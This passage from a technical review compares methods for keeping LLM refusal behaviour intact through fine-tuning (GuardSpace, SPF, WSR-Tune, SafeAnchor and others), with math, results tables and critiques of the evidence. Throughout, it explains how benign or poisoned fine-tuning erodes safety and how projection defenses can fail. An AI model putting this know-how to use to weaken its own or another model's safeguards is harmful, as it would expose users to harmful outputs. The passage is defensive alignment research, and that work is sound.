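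The accuracy comparison is less convincing. GuardSpace used adapters of rank 128, while the other methods used rank 8, so each GuardSpace adapter had 16 times as many trainable parameters. Even so, GuardSpace was not always more accurate. Gemma-2-9B scored 77.2% on GSM8K before training, 74.2% after AsFT and 70.2% after GuardSpace.

The projector also needs enough prompts. With 120 prompts, the harmful score was 24.8%, and with more than about 220 it settled at 4% to 6%. Zhang and colleagues built projectors from three prompt collections and from a mixture of them. All of them did better than AsFT, so the method doesn't depend on one particular collection. A harder test would use harmful training examples in a form the recorded prompts don't cover, such as another language or a cipher.

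### WSR-Tune: changing coordinates before freezing

Kim, Won and colleagues (October 2026) suggest another reason why freezing individual weights works poorly. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, they argue that the information needed for refusal is spread over so many weights that freezing some leaves the rest free to change during fine-tuning. Their method, WSR-Tune, first rewrites each weight matrix in coordinates where that information should be more concentrated.

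They run harmful prompts paired with refusals through the model and collect the inputs H that reach a matrix W. The eigenvectors of HHᵀ, in order of decreasing energy, become the columns of a square matrix Q. The rewritten matrix is

W̃ = WQ.

Since Q only rotates the coordinates, W̃ contains the same information as W. Each entry of W̃ describes how strongly one output responds to one input direction found on the safety examples, instead of to one original coordinate. Kim and colleagues then add up |∂L/∂W̃_ij| over the safety examples, freeze the entries with the largest totals in each layer, and train the others.

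They compared this with freezing entries of the original matrix in a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B. The scores are averages over plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak, and a lower score means a safer model.

| Training | Attack score |
|---|---|
| Nothing frozen | 53.84 |
| 10% frozen, original coordinates | 33.95 |
| 30% frozen, original coordinates | 21.44 |
| 50% frozen, original coordinates | 18.43 |
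| 10% frozen, new coordinates | 14.67 |

Freezing a tenth of the entries in the new coordinates protected the model better than freezing half of them in the old ones, so the choice of coordinates matters a great deal, at least in this model. The comparison doesn't include task accuracy, so the new coordinates may also have made the task harder to learn. A useful control would rotate the weights with directions from harmless prompts, or with random ones.

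WSR-Tune is closely related to a null-space projector. Freezing every entry in one column of W̃ would make the update zero along that input direction, as a projector does. WSR-Tune freezes individual entries instead, so it can protect a direction's effect on some outputs and leave the others free. However, the update can still change the layer's response to harmful prompts, so the projector's exact guarantee no longer holds.

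### SPF: removing only the conflicts

A projector blocks every change in the model's response to the protected inputs, including changes that would strengthen refusal. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, propose a less restrictive rule called safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF). They report that safety gradients lie in a low-dimensional subspace, that task gradients spread over many more dimensions, and that the two often point in conflicting directions. At each training step, SPF removes the part of the task gradient that conflicts with the safety subspace.

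The simplest case has one safety direction. Let g be the gradient of the task loss and s the gradient of the safety loss, scaled to length 1. Training moves the weights along −g. If g · s is negative, this step raises the safety loss, so we replace g with

g − (g · s)s.

With s = (0, 1) and g = (3, −1), the dot product is −1 and the corrected gradient is (3, 0). With g = (3, 1), the step would lower both losses, so a rule that removes only conflicts would leave the gradient unchanged.

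The SPF paper reports that a single example is enough to estimate the main safety direction, so the method takes little compute. As with the similar finding in *Safety at One Shot*, the estimated direction could partly represent the repeated wording of refusals. The SPF paper also reports that the method keeps task performance and recovers nearly all of the original safety, even when the training data is adversarial, and it proves a bound on how far safety can drift.

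Correcting gradients gives weaker control than projecting weights. A gradient describes the loss only near the current weights, and curvature can bring the conflict back, as the next section explains. The optimizer can also undo part of the correction. Adam, a common choice, rescales each weight's gradient separately. If s = (0.6, 0.8) and the corrected gradient is (1.6, −1.2), which is perpendicular to s, Adam's first step changes both weights by the same magnitude, as if the gradient were (1, −1). The dot product of (1, −1) and s is −0.2, so the step conflicts with safety again. SPACE-LoRA avoids this problem by projecting the matrix A itself after every optimizer step.

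### Tests by other researchers

The results so far come from the developers of each method. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, compared several of these defenses while testing one of their own. They first trained three models on 5,000 safe answers from BeaverTails, then fine-tuned each with LoRA on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. They averaged the results over three random seeds. Their harmful score is the share of a model's replies to 700 new prompts flagged by a moderation model.

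The defenses Entesari and Fazlyab tested include SafeGrad, a similar method to SPF that also removes conflicts between task and safety gradients. Their own method uses a "chance constraint" meant to ensure that no more than 5% of the safety examples become less probable by more than a set amount, because a good average can hide severe damage on a few prompts. When a training step would violate the constraint, the method makes the smallest correction that prevents this. Each cell below gives the harmful score, followed by accuracy on GSM8K.

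| Method | Qwen-3.5-4B | Qwen-3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.0% / 17.0% | 54.6% / 25.0% | 78.6% / 17.5% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 63.7% / 63.3% | 68.1% / 30.0% | 89.4% / 35.5% |
| SaLoRA | 65.6% / 65.5% | 71.0% / 25.8% | 89.5% / 33.3% |
| AsFT | 34.8% / 13.8% | 52.9% / 23.5% | 79.6% / 20.5% |
| Safe LoRA | 35.8% / 13.5% | 50.1% / 25.8% | 77.8% / 17.3% |
| SafeGrad | 49.5% / 54.2% | 61.3% / 31.7% | 82.4% / 35.8% |
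| Chance constraint | 36.0% / 26.7% | 54.8% / 32.5% | 79.4% / 26.8% |

AsFT kept harm close to its starting level in all three models, but the models learned little or no math. Safe LoRA had the same problem. In Qwen-3.5-4B, ordinary LoRA raised math accuracy by 46 points, while both of these methods slightly lowered it. We would expect this if AsFT mainly keeps updates small. AsFT did better on an easier task, classifying the sentiment of film reviews. It raised Llama's accuracy from 83.0% to 98.2%, close to the 99.5% for ordinary LoRA, and the harmful score was 80.0% instead of 91.0%. A small update may be enough for sentiment classification but not for math.

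SafeGrad was more selective. It removed about half of the added harm in the two Qwen models and about two thirds in Llama, while keeping 80% of the accuracy gain in Qwen-3.5-4B and all of it in the other two. No other defense in the table reduced harm while keeping as much of the gain in all three models. This is encouraging for SPF, although the two methods are not identical and much of the added harm remained.

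SaLoRA gave no protection in these runs. However, Entesari and Fazlyab describe it as projecting a safety direction out of the gradient at every step, while the original method uses a fixed module and special starting values, so their result may be weak evidence about the original method. The GuardSpace team also tried to reproduce SaLoRA, but left it out of their tables because it did worse than every other method they compared. Neither result is conclusive, but together they are a good reason not to rely on SaLoRA's original results until someone reproduces them.

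Some disagreement between studies of these defenses is normal. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, ran attacks and defenses under one shared protocol and found that how well a defense works depends on both the model's architecture and its state of alignment.

That finding matters for reading Entesari and Fazlyab's table, because two of their three models were poorly aligned from the start. Training on safe answers, which was supposed to make the models safer, lowered the harmful score of Qwen-3.5-4B from 43.0% to 35.0% but raised that of Qwen-3.5-9B from 43.4% to 54.6% and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 55.3% to 78.6%. In the two models that got worse, a defense that perfectly preserved the starting behavior would have preserved bad answers to most harmful prompts. The Qwen-3.5-4B results are therefore the most informative.

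Entesari and Fazlyab did not test GuardSpace, SPF or WSR-Tune. Their experiments, like those in the AsFT and GuardSpace papers, measure harmful replies and task accuracy but not over-refusal. This omission is a particular concern for GuardSpace, because a null-space projector leaves the adapter free to change how the model responds to harmless prompts.

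## Does an update that starts outside the subspace stay outside?

Springer and colleagues argue that an update can start at a right angle to the safety subspace and bend into it later, because training follows a curved path. Projecting every training step takes extra work, so a developer might prefer to check once, before training, that the gradient on the new data has almost no component in the subspace. By their argument, passing that check does not show that the update will be safe.

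### Why a random update should be harmless

Springer and colleagues begin with an idealized case in which fine-tuning moves the weights in a random direction. Let F be the Fisher matrix for safe answers, n the number of weights and η the length of the update. The average log-probability of the safe answers should then fall by about

η² × (sum of F's eigenvalues) / 2n.

Suppose a model has 8 billion weights, and its Fisher matrix has 100 eigenvalues equal to 100 and the rest equal to zero. A random update of length 1 lowers the log-probability by 0.0000006 on average. An update of the same length that lies entirely in the 100 sensitive directions lowers it by 50.

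Real fine-tuning often does far more damage than this calculation predicts. Springer and colleagues attribute the gap to two simplifications. The calculation treats the update's direction as random, although the task shapes it, and it holds F fixed, although F changes as the weights move. But the gap doesn't show that paths curve, because an update shaped by the task could have a component in the safety subspace from the first step. That component would grow in proportion to training time t, and the safety loss would grow as t². Springer and colleagues call this the first-order regime. Their main results are about updates that start with almost no such component.

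### The Alignment Instability Condition

Let g be the gradient of the task loss at the starting weights, and H the matrix of that loss's second derivatives. The vector Hg describes how the gradient changes as the weights move along it. Let P be the projection onto the d leading eigenvectors of F. The Alignment Instability Condition then has three parts:

- Safety is sensitive to only a few directions. The d leading eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the others add up to no more than a small number ε.
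- The task gradient starts almost perpendicular to those directions, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
- The path bends toward them, so ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ for some positive γ.

The factor F^½ multiplies each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue, which gives more weight to movement in sensitive directions.

One theorem describes the path under gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps. After a short time t, the weights have moved by about

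−tg + ½t²Hg.

The −tg term adds almost nothing inside the safety subspace, so the weighted movement there is at least about ½γt². A second theorem gives the cost of this movement, which is at least about half its square. Together they give

safety loss ≥ about ½(½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8.

Doubling the training time would therefore multiply the safety loss by 16, compared with 4 in the first-order regime. (The paper gives the law as λγ²t⁴, leaving out constants, but γ already includes the effect of λ.)

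### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights, x and y, which both start at zero. The task loss is −x − cxy, and the safety loss is λy²/2, so y is the safety direction. The gradient of the task loss is

(−1 − cy, −cx).

At the start the gradient is (−1, 0), so the first step changes only x. Once x is positive, increasing y also lowers the task loss, so training starts to increase y. With c = 0.1 and a step size of 1, the weights go from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 0.1). With very small steps, x is about t and y is about ct²/2 after time t.

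Now let λ = 100. At t = 1, y is about 0.05 and the safety loss is about 0.125. At t = 2, y is about 0.2 and the loss is about 2, 16 times as much. The theory gives the same numbers, since γ = √100 × 0.1 = 1.

A check at the start would show no overlap, so this training run would pass. This part of the argument is correct, and it applies to any test that uses only the first gradient.

If we project every step to remove its y component, y stays at zero and so does the safety loss. The task loss is only slightly higher, at −2.00 instead of −2.05 when t = 2. Even a single projection at the end of training would work here, because it would set y back to zero and keep x. A method like SPF, which removes conflicts between the task and safety gradients, would have no conflict to remove at first. If it kept checking, it would detect one as soon as y began to grow.

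Springer and colleagues nevertheless say that projecting updates into null spaces gives only temporary protection, and they cite the GuardSpace paper as an example. But GuardSpace builds its projector into the adapter, so the projection applies throughout training. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) also computes a projection once, on the aligned model, and applies it to every weight update. The bending of the training path can't by itself make these methods fail. They can fail only if they protect the wrong subspace, either because it was misidentified or because the sensitive directions change during training.

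### When the safe region curves

A small change to the example shows what turning can do. Let the safety loss be

λ(y − kx²)²/2,

so that the model is perfectly safe anywhere on the curve y = kx². At the starting point, the sensitive direction is still y and all three parts of the condition still hold with the same numbers. As x grows, the curve bends and the sensitive direction turns with it. With k = 0.05, it has turned by about 11 degrees when x reaches 2.

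The table shows the safety loss at t = 2. "Fixed projection" removes the y part of every step. "Updated projection" recomputes the sensitive direction before each very small step and removes the part of the step along that direction.

| Safe region | Ordinary training | Fixed projection | Updated projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (k = 0) | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Curves toward positive y (k = 0.05) | 0.0002 | 2.0 | 0 |
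| Curves toward negative y (k = −0.05) | 8.1 | 2.0 | 0 |

The fixed projection fails in both curved cases, which supports Springer and colleagues' advice to keep updating the subspace. When the region curves toward positive y, the projection itself causes the damage, because ordinary training without it happened to follow the curve.

That case is also a counterexample to the fourth-power law as the paper states it. The run meets all three parts of the condition, but its safety loss grows roughly as the eighth power of time and stays tiny. The gap is in the step that combines the two theorems. The cost theorem allows an error proportional to the cube of the distance moved, and that distance grows like t, so the error can grow like t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. The paper's appendix covers a turning subspace, but it proves fourth-power growth only if the turning is weak enough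 compared with the bending of the path.

So the condition describes a way safety can fail, and the paper's word "inevitable" is too strong. In a June 2026 abstract, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, including Springer, more carefully describe the framework as giving conditions under which static first-order protection "can fail".

How much the sensitive directions turn in real models has to be measured. Asif and Amiri take the drift of their refusal cone as evidence that the refusal geometry itself shifts, rather than that the model just stops using it. But the cone is a set of activation directions, and it may have moved because the model was already refusing less. *SafeAnchor* re-estimates its Fisher subspace after each new task for the reason Springer and colleagues give, though the subspace could still turn during a task.

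### What the overlap score predicted

Springer and colleagues tested their theory on Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained each model on seven datasets, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Three datasets were benign: dialogue summaries, 100 random Alpaca examples and 100 math problems from GSM8K. They call three others "seemingly benign": 100 Alpaca examples that other researchers had chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful data, 100 pieces of risky financial advice and 100 pieces of bad medical advice. The seventh contained 100 harmful requests with harmful answers.

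Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model, then rated replies to the 520 AdvBench requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Training data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Random Alpaca | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Selected Alpaca | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
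| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

The paper says that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the Llama LoRA runs scored 1.10, slightly below the starting model.

The researchers computed the overlap score δᵀFδ from each run's finished update. Under full fine-tuning, the two bad-advice datasets scored similarly to the harmful answers, and the benign datasets scored much lower. The selected Alpaca data was an exception because it did a lot of damage, but its score was not clearly higher than those of the benign sets. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from compressing the gradients, or the variety of the Alpaca examples, may explain this.

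The GSM8K result in Qwen looks like another problem. Full fine-tuning on GSM8K raised harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42, not far below the 3.68 for the selected Alpaca data. If its overlap score was as low as the paper's description of the benign datasets implies, the model became more harmful despite a low score.

With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues offer two possible reasons. LoRA can introduce intruder dimensions, which may make the starting model's Fisher matrix a poor guide. LoRA's restricted updates may also strengthen the bending effect, which the score doesn't capture. The unclear result is a serious limitation because most of the defenses in this field are meant for LoRA.

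These experiments support the modest claim that some harmful updates overlap more with the sensitive directions of the starting model. They don't test the theory's more distinctive claims, including that the first gradient is nearly perpendicular to the subspace and that the safety loss grows with the fourth power of time. The researchers also did not compute Hg for real models, because it required too much computation. Training on harmful answers probably has a component in the safety subspace from the first step, which could explain a high overlap score without any bending. Although the paper presents the score as a way to assess risk in advance, computing it requires the finished weight update.

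### Does the damage need a curved path?

Guo and colleagues provide the best evidence that a check at the start of training can miss a later loss of safety. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched the gradient from harmful data, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 that matched least. The attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. Choosing examples with a second ranking method gave 66.7%. Selecting the examples that matched least therefore reduced the damage, but the model still lost much of its refusal behavior.

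We would expect this if harmless-looking updates bend toward unsafe weights. But an example that matches harmful data less than other Alpaca examples do can still have some component in the safety subspace. The first ranking reduced the damage by more than 20 points, so the direction of the early gradients clearly matters too.

Checks on the starting model can also be useful. *GradShield* (2026) treats a training example as harmful if a gradient step on it would lower a safety score. In theory, the method needs gradients from every checkpoint, but the researchers use only the starting model and a single safety example, and report that this works well in practice. Such a check should catch examples that directly oppose safety, but it is less useful when no single example looks harmful.

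In one set of experiments, much of the drift was already present after the first update. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) starts from the idea that later training pulls a model back toward the behavior it had before alignment. The researchers defined a fixed "reversion direction" from the model's training history and compared it with the change in the model's activations. The cosine was 0.43 after one update and 0.65 by step 20. Squaring these figures shows that the direction held about 18% of the change's energy at first and 42% later. The increase leaves room for a curved path, but the movement did not start out perpendicular. (The reversion direction is not a Fisher subspace, so this doesn't test the condition itself.)

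The same researchers then blocked movement along that direction, and harmfulness fell from 19.0% to 8.5% with little loss in task performance. So blocking one fixed direction helped, at least over 100 steps. But the intervention may have done more than block movement, because the final cosine was −0.21, which means the model had moved the opposite way.

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues offer another explanation for side effects. They prove a lower bound on how much fine-tuning on a few examples changes unrelated behavior when training minimizes squared error. The bound depends on how much the changes that small weight updates can produce on the new examples overlap with those they can produce on other inputs. When the overlap is large, some side effects are unavoidable even if the subspace does not turn.

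### Smoothness and the starting point

The theorems assume that the task gradient and the Fisher matrix vary smoothly near the starting weights. This common assumption guarantees the result only for some short period, and the paper doesn't say how short. The law can't hold for a whole training run. Under it, going from 100 examples to 5,000, as Guo and colleagues did, would multiply the loss by more than six million if training time grew in proportion to the number of examples. Real training also uses finite steps, random batches and optimizers such as Adam, so its path can differ from gradient flow.

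*Anchoring Refusal Direction* found that the refusal direction moved most in the first epoch, then slowed. That doesn't look like accelerating drift, although measurements an epoch apart could miss an acceleration in the first few steps.

The assumption about the starting model matters more. Springer and colleagues assume that this model already matches the ideal distribution of safe answers, in which case no small change to the weights can make it safer. The slope of the safety loss is therefore zero, so the loss begins with a squared term. Their appendix gives a weaker condition that doesn't require a perfect match but still requires a slope of zero.

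Real aligned models can usually become safer, as Qwen-3-4b did when Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained it on grade-school math. If the slope isn't zero, safety can rise or fall in proportion to t. Suppose the safety loss in the two-weight example also rises by 0.05 for each unit of x. At t = 0.5, this adds 0.025, about three times the 0.008 from the fourth-power term. The linear term dominates early on, and a check at the start could detect it.

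Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, develop a theory that doesn't require a perfectly aligned starting model. They track the probability that a model gives an aligned answer. At each point in an answer, let p be the probability that the completed answer will be aligned. The first-order effect of a training step is then proportional to

p(1 − p).

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.02 when p is 0.98. A very safe model therefore changes slowly at first, but the effect disappears only when p is exactly 0 or 1.

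Springer and colleagues cite sudden failures as evidence for their theory, but the formula also suggests another explanation. A simple example treats the whole answer as a single choice and starts with 2% harmful answers. If training lowers the log-odds of refusal by 2 in each period, the harmful share rises from 2% to 13%, then 53%, then 89%. The model seems stable and then collapses, even though the push toward compliance is constant and the training path doesn't bend.

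Huang and colleagues also make a simplifying assumption, that the way training on one example affects others stays roughly stable. They trained base models to be safe and then trained them on unsafe answers, and the models quickly returned to their earlier behavior. The researchers could not directly measure the forces in their theory, so they describe the experiments only as consistent with it.

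Guo and colleagues found that extra safety training reduced the largest eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix about a hundredfold in most layers, so the safer model started out less sensitive to small weight changes. Benign fine-tuning then raised the sensitivity again in the last layer. If sensitivity rises during training, a calculation based on the starting model will underestimate the damage.

But their measure would change in this way even if the model only became less certain of its refusals. They averaged squared gradients over a fixed set of refusals from the safety training data, and those gradients are close to zero when the model is almost certain to produce the refusal. For a simple choice between refusing and complying, the squared gradient with respect to the log-odds is (1 − p)², where p is now the probability of refusing. It grows a hundredfold when p falls from 99% to 90%. The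 increase could therefore be a result of weakened refusal as much as a cause. The eigenvalues also don't show whether the sensitive directions turned, which determines whether a fixed projector keeps working.

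## What happens when a model is updated many times?

Most of the tests so far covered a single round of fine-tuning, but a company might train the same model on medicine, then on law, then on programming. Small losses can add up over these rounds. A model that keeps 95% of its remaining refusals in each round has about 60% of its original refusals left after ten. The directions that matter for safety may also rotate during training, so a subspace measured before the first round may be the wrong one to protect by the fifth. If developers also protect what the model learned in each round, fewer directions are free to change in the next.

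Researchers in continual learning, the study of training a model on one task after another, have long worked on the same problem for ordinary skills. They call the loss of earlier skills catastrophic forgetting.

### Keeping new tasks out of old directions

Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, proposed a rule that many later methods follow. After a network has learned task A, they take a sample of its examples and compute the gradient of the network's score for each correct answer. These gradients are the weight changes that alter the outputs most. The researchers turn them into perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … of length 1. During task B, they replace each training gradient g with

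g − (g · v₁)v₁ − (g · v₂)v₂ − …

A small step along the result leaves the outputs on the sampled examples almost unchanged.

The method uses the gradient of the output rather than the loss, because the loss gradient is close to zero on examples the network already gets right and so carries little information about what to protect. Fisher subspaces for safety have this weakness, so the refusals to which the model assigns the highest probability contribute least to them.

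The stored gradients are exact only at the weights where training on task A ended. Farajtabar and colleagues found that large learning rates, which move the weights further from that point, made the method less effective. They also used the method to train a small network on five versions of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each with the pixels in a different order. After all five, accuracy on the first version was 79.5%, compared with 60.6% for ordinary training and 93.2% for a network trained on all five together. Accuracy was still lower on the first version than on the second, third and fourth, which scored 88.9%, 89.6% and 91.8%.

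Storage is another obstacle. The researchers kept 200 gradients per task, which for an 8-billion-weight model would take about 3.2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, avoid this by using earlier LoRA updates as a stand-in for the gradients. Their method, O-LoRA, gives each task its own adapter B_tA_t, freezes the earlier ones, and adds a penalty to the loss:

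λ × (sum over earlier tasks i of ‖B_iᵀB_t‖²).

The penalty is zero when the new adapter's output directions are all perpendicular to those of the earlier adapters. *CoDe-LoRA* (2026) states the rule for input directions instead, as A_iA_tᵀ = 0.

Neither version offers the guarantee of a null-space projector. Under the output rule, an old task's prompts can still activate the new adapter, and a change in a new output direction can still alter the answer. SaLoRA has the same weakness. Under the input rule, the new adapter does not respond to the directions that earlier adapters responded to, but old prompts also have components in other directions, which can still activate it.

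O-LoRA nevertheless reduced forgetting. On five text-classification tasks, a T5 model trained with O-LoRA averaged 75.8%, compared with 43.7% for one adapter trained on the tasks in turn and 80.0% for training on all of them at once. Giving each task a fresh adapter without the penalty reached 66.4%, so most of the gain came from the fresh adapters. With 15 tasks, the average was 69.6% with the penalty and 61.2% without it.

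### How much room is left?

If each task's update has rank 16 and must be perpendicular to all the others, 256 tasks would use up a 4,096-dimensional output space. Problems could start much earlier if only some of those directions are useful. *ChainLoRA* (2026) calls this parameter-space crowding and argues that separating tasks too strictly leaves less capacity for later ones.

*Beyond Endpoint Scores* (2026) tested O-LoRA on 24 monthly batches of new facts. O-LoRA retained slightly less than ordinary sequential LoRA, with an average score of 0.644 compared with 0.657. Its overlap with earlier updates rose almost linearly, from 0.0020 at the second update to 0.0476 at the twenty-third, which the paper describes as consistent with growing pressure on the available space.

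The rise in overlap is weak evidence of crowding, because the measure appears to add up the overlap with every earlier update. The second update has one predecessor and the twenty-third has 22, so a constant overlap of 0.002 with each would give a total of 0.044. In the final month, the overlap jumped to 0.20, but that month's batch was also about a quarter smaller than the others.

A defense that protects only safety has less to fear from crowding, because it doesn't have to reserve new directions for every task.

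### Does the angle between tasks predict forgetting?

By the reasoning behind orthogonal gradient descent, tasks with perpendicular gradients should interfere least. Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, proposes a formula for LoRA:

forgetting = α(1 − cos²θ) + β,

where θ is the smallest principal angle between the gradient subspaces of two tasks. On synthetic tasks with controlled angles, Steele fitted α = 1.93 and β = −0.07, and the angle term had a correlation of 0.994 with forgetting.

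Because α is positive, the formula predicts the most forgetting when the tasks are perpendicular. It gives 0.41 at 30 degrees and 1.86 at 90 degrees. Orthogonal gradient descent assumes the opposite. Steele acknowledges that the sign is surprising and suggests that the more distinct tasks in these experiments were also easier to forget.

The derivation doesn't resolve the conflict. Its first-order term is proportional to cos θ, which is zero when the tasks are perpendicular, but the next line replaces that term with one that is largest at that angle. The formula is a curve fitted to data, and the theory gives no reason to expect its sign to hold elsewhere.

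The results on real data are mixed. Steele split CIFAR-100, a set of labeled images, into ten tasks and trained a vision model on them in sequence. Across pairs of tasks, the correlation between angle and forgetting was −0.507, so the model tended to forget less when the angle was larger. A layer-by-layer analysis gave a positive correlation of 0.525. Steele had only eight to ten task pairs, too few to tell whether the correlation is positive or negative, and notes that with eight pairs a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.9.

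Steele also compared O-LoRA with ordinary LoRA and found similar forgetting, 12.9% with O-LoRA and 13.5% with LoRA. O-LoRA's penalty hardly changed the angle it was supposed to increase, which averaged about 61 degrees, compared with 60 for LoRA. Steele proposes that forgetting was similar because the tasks were already well separated, but 60 degrees is well below the nearly 90 degrees expected by chance.

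Steele also claims that forgetting barely depends on LoRA's rank when the angle between tasks is large. That held on the synthetic tasks, but on CIFAR-100 forgetting rose from 8.6% at rank 4 to 13.5% at rank 8. The experiments used small vision and language models and did not measure safety, so a large angle between two tasks is not yet a reason to expect a model to keep refusing harmful requests.

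### SafeAnchor: one protected subspace for many domains

Orthogonal gradient descent and O-LoRA protect the tasks that a developer has already trained on. Guo, Wu and Yiu apply the idea to safety in SafeAnchor, which repeats the following steps for each new domain:

1. Find the Fisher subspace for safety, keeping 90% of the eigenvalue sum as described earlier. This takes about eight directions per layer on average.
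2. Train on the domain, but remove some or all of the part of each task gradient that lies in this subspace. An extra loss keeps the model's output probabilities on the safety examples close to their values before the current domain.
3. Test the model on 200 harmful prompts. If its refusal rate is below 95% of the original rate, train for 200 more steps on a mixture of safety and domain data.
4. Compute the subspace again and merge it with the old one.

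In the second step, SafeAnchor replaces the gradient g with

g − (1 − a)Πg, where a = max(0, 1 − 0.5 × tr F).

Π is the projection onto the safety subspace, and tr F is the sum of the Fisher eigenvalues in that layer. If tr F is 0.5, a is 0.75 and SafeAnchor removes a quarter of the safety component. If tr F is 2 or more, SafeAnchor removes all of it.

The merging step puts the old and new directions side by side, applies SVD and again keeps 90% of the energy. Suppose an old direction and its replacement have a cosine of 0.9. SVD turns them into a direction halfway between the two, with 95% of the energy, and a perpendicular one with the other 5%. Only the halfway direction is kept, and it lies about 13 degrees from the current safety direction. Merging stops the protected subspace from growing, but leaves it lagging behind the model's current safety direction.

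The extra loss has a similar weakness. It compares the model with its state before training on the current domain, so a small change in one domain becomes part of the reference for the next. Only the test in step 3 compares the model with the original.

Guo, Wu and Yiu trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on five domains in turn. Their safety score averages the refusal rate on HarmBench, truthfulness on TruthfulQA, and freedom from social bias on BBQ. SafeGrad removes conflicts between task and safety gradients. "Safety data" means that BeaverTails examples made up 10% of each training set.

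| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Programming | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| Safety data | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeGrad | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

Small losses added up even for SafeAnchor, whose safety score fell about two points per domain, though the losses showed no sign of accelerating. After three domains, SafeAnchor averaged 61.4% on the domain tests, close to ordinary LoRA's 62.7%. O-LoRA's safety score at that stage was 48.7, only five points above ordinary LoRA's. We would expect this, because O-LoRA has no adapter for the original alignment training and so doesn't protect it.

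SafeAnchor's final scores were between 83.9 and 85.2 across all six orders of the first three domains, while ordinary LoRA's were between 40.5 and 44.9. The order mattered more in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's replay experiments, where much of the variation was associated with which task came last. Under a short GCG attack, models trained with SafeAnchor refused 78.4% of harmful requests, compared with 54.6% for SafeGrad and 31.2% for ordinary LoRA.

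The safety score alone is a poor guide to refusal. Losing every refusal would lower it by at most 33 points, yet ordinary LoRA lost 48 points across three domains, so truthfulness or bias must also have become much worse. SafeAnchor's loss of 6.2 points could reflect a fall of nearly 19 points in the refusal rate if the other two parts of the score stayed the same. The study did not measure over-refusal, and it tested only 7-billion-parameter models.

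### What does projection add to replay?

Replay means training again on stored examples of earlier behavior, in this case safe answers. SafeAnchor combines replay with projection, and the researchers added the parts one at a time to see what each contributed over three domains.

| Version | Safety score | Domain score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Safety data only | 64.8 | 60.9 |
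| Full projection in every layer | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| Projection with adjustable strength | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| With the extra loss | 83.7 | 61.1 |
| With monitoring and replay (SafeAnchor) | 85.2 | 61.4 |
| SafeAnchor without subspace updates | 80.1 | 61.0 |

Projection accounts for almost all of the improvement. Monitoring and replay added 1.5 points, but the replay step ran only three times in 15 rounds of training, so this figure doesn't show what replay could do alone. Mixing in safety data throughout is a fairer comparison, and it scored 17.6 points below projection with adjustable strength.

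Full projection lowered the domain score by 4.4 points, although it removed only about eight of the 131,072 directions in a typical attention adapter. Eight random directions would hold about 0.006% of a gradient, so domain training must have relied on the protected directions far more than chance would predict. This is evidence against the idea that safety behavior occupies a subspace that other learning seldom uses. However, some of the protected directions may serve helpfulness rather than safety.

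Oddly, safety rose when the researchers let part of the safety component back in. This may be because full projection also blocks changes that would strengthen refusal.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, reached a different verdict on replay. They treat alignment as the first task and a customer's data as the second. With only one update after alignment, their study can't show how losses accumulate, but it compares a wider range of methods:

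- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to each weight in proportion to its own Fisher value.
- Learning without Forgetting (LwF) keeps the model's last activations on the customer's data close to those of the aligned model.
- A-GEM removes the part of a task gradient that opposes the average gradient on stored safety examples.
- Dark Experience Replay (DER) stores the aligned model's output scores z on safety examples and adds the penalty λ‖f(x) − z‖², where f(x) are the current scores.
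- Refresh Learning replays safety examples and adds a brief unlearning step before each update.
- MagMax merges the alignment and task updates after training, taking the larger change for each weight.

Llama-2-7B was aligned on 10,000 examples, then trained with LoRA on 5,000 math problems. The methods that store safety examples kept 250 of them. In the poisoned runs, a tenth of the customer's data was harmful. The last column gives refusals of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests after poisoned training.

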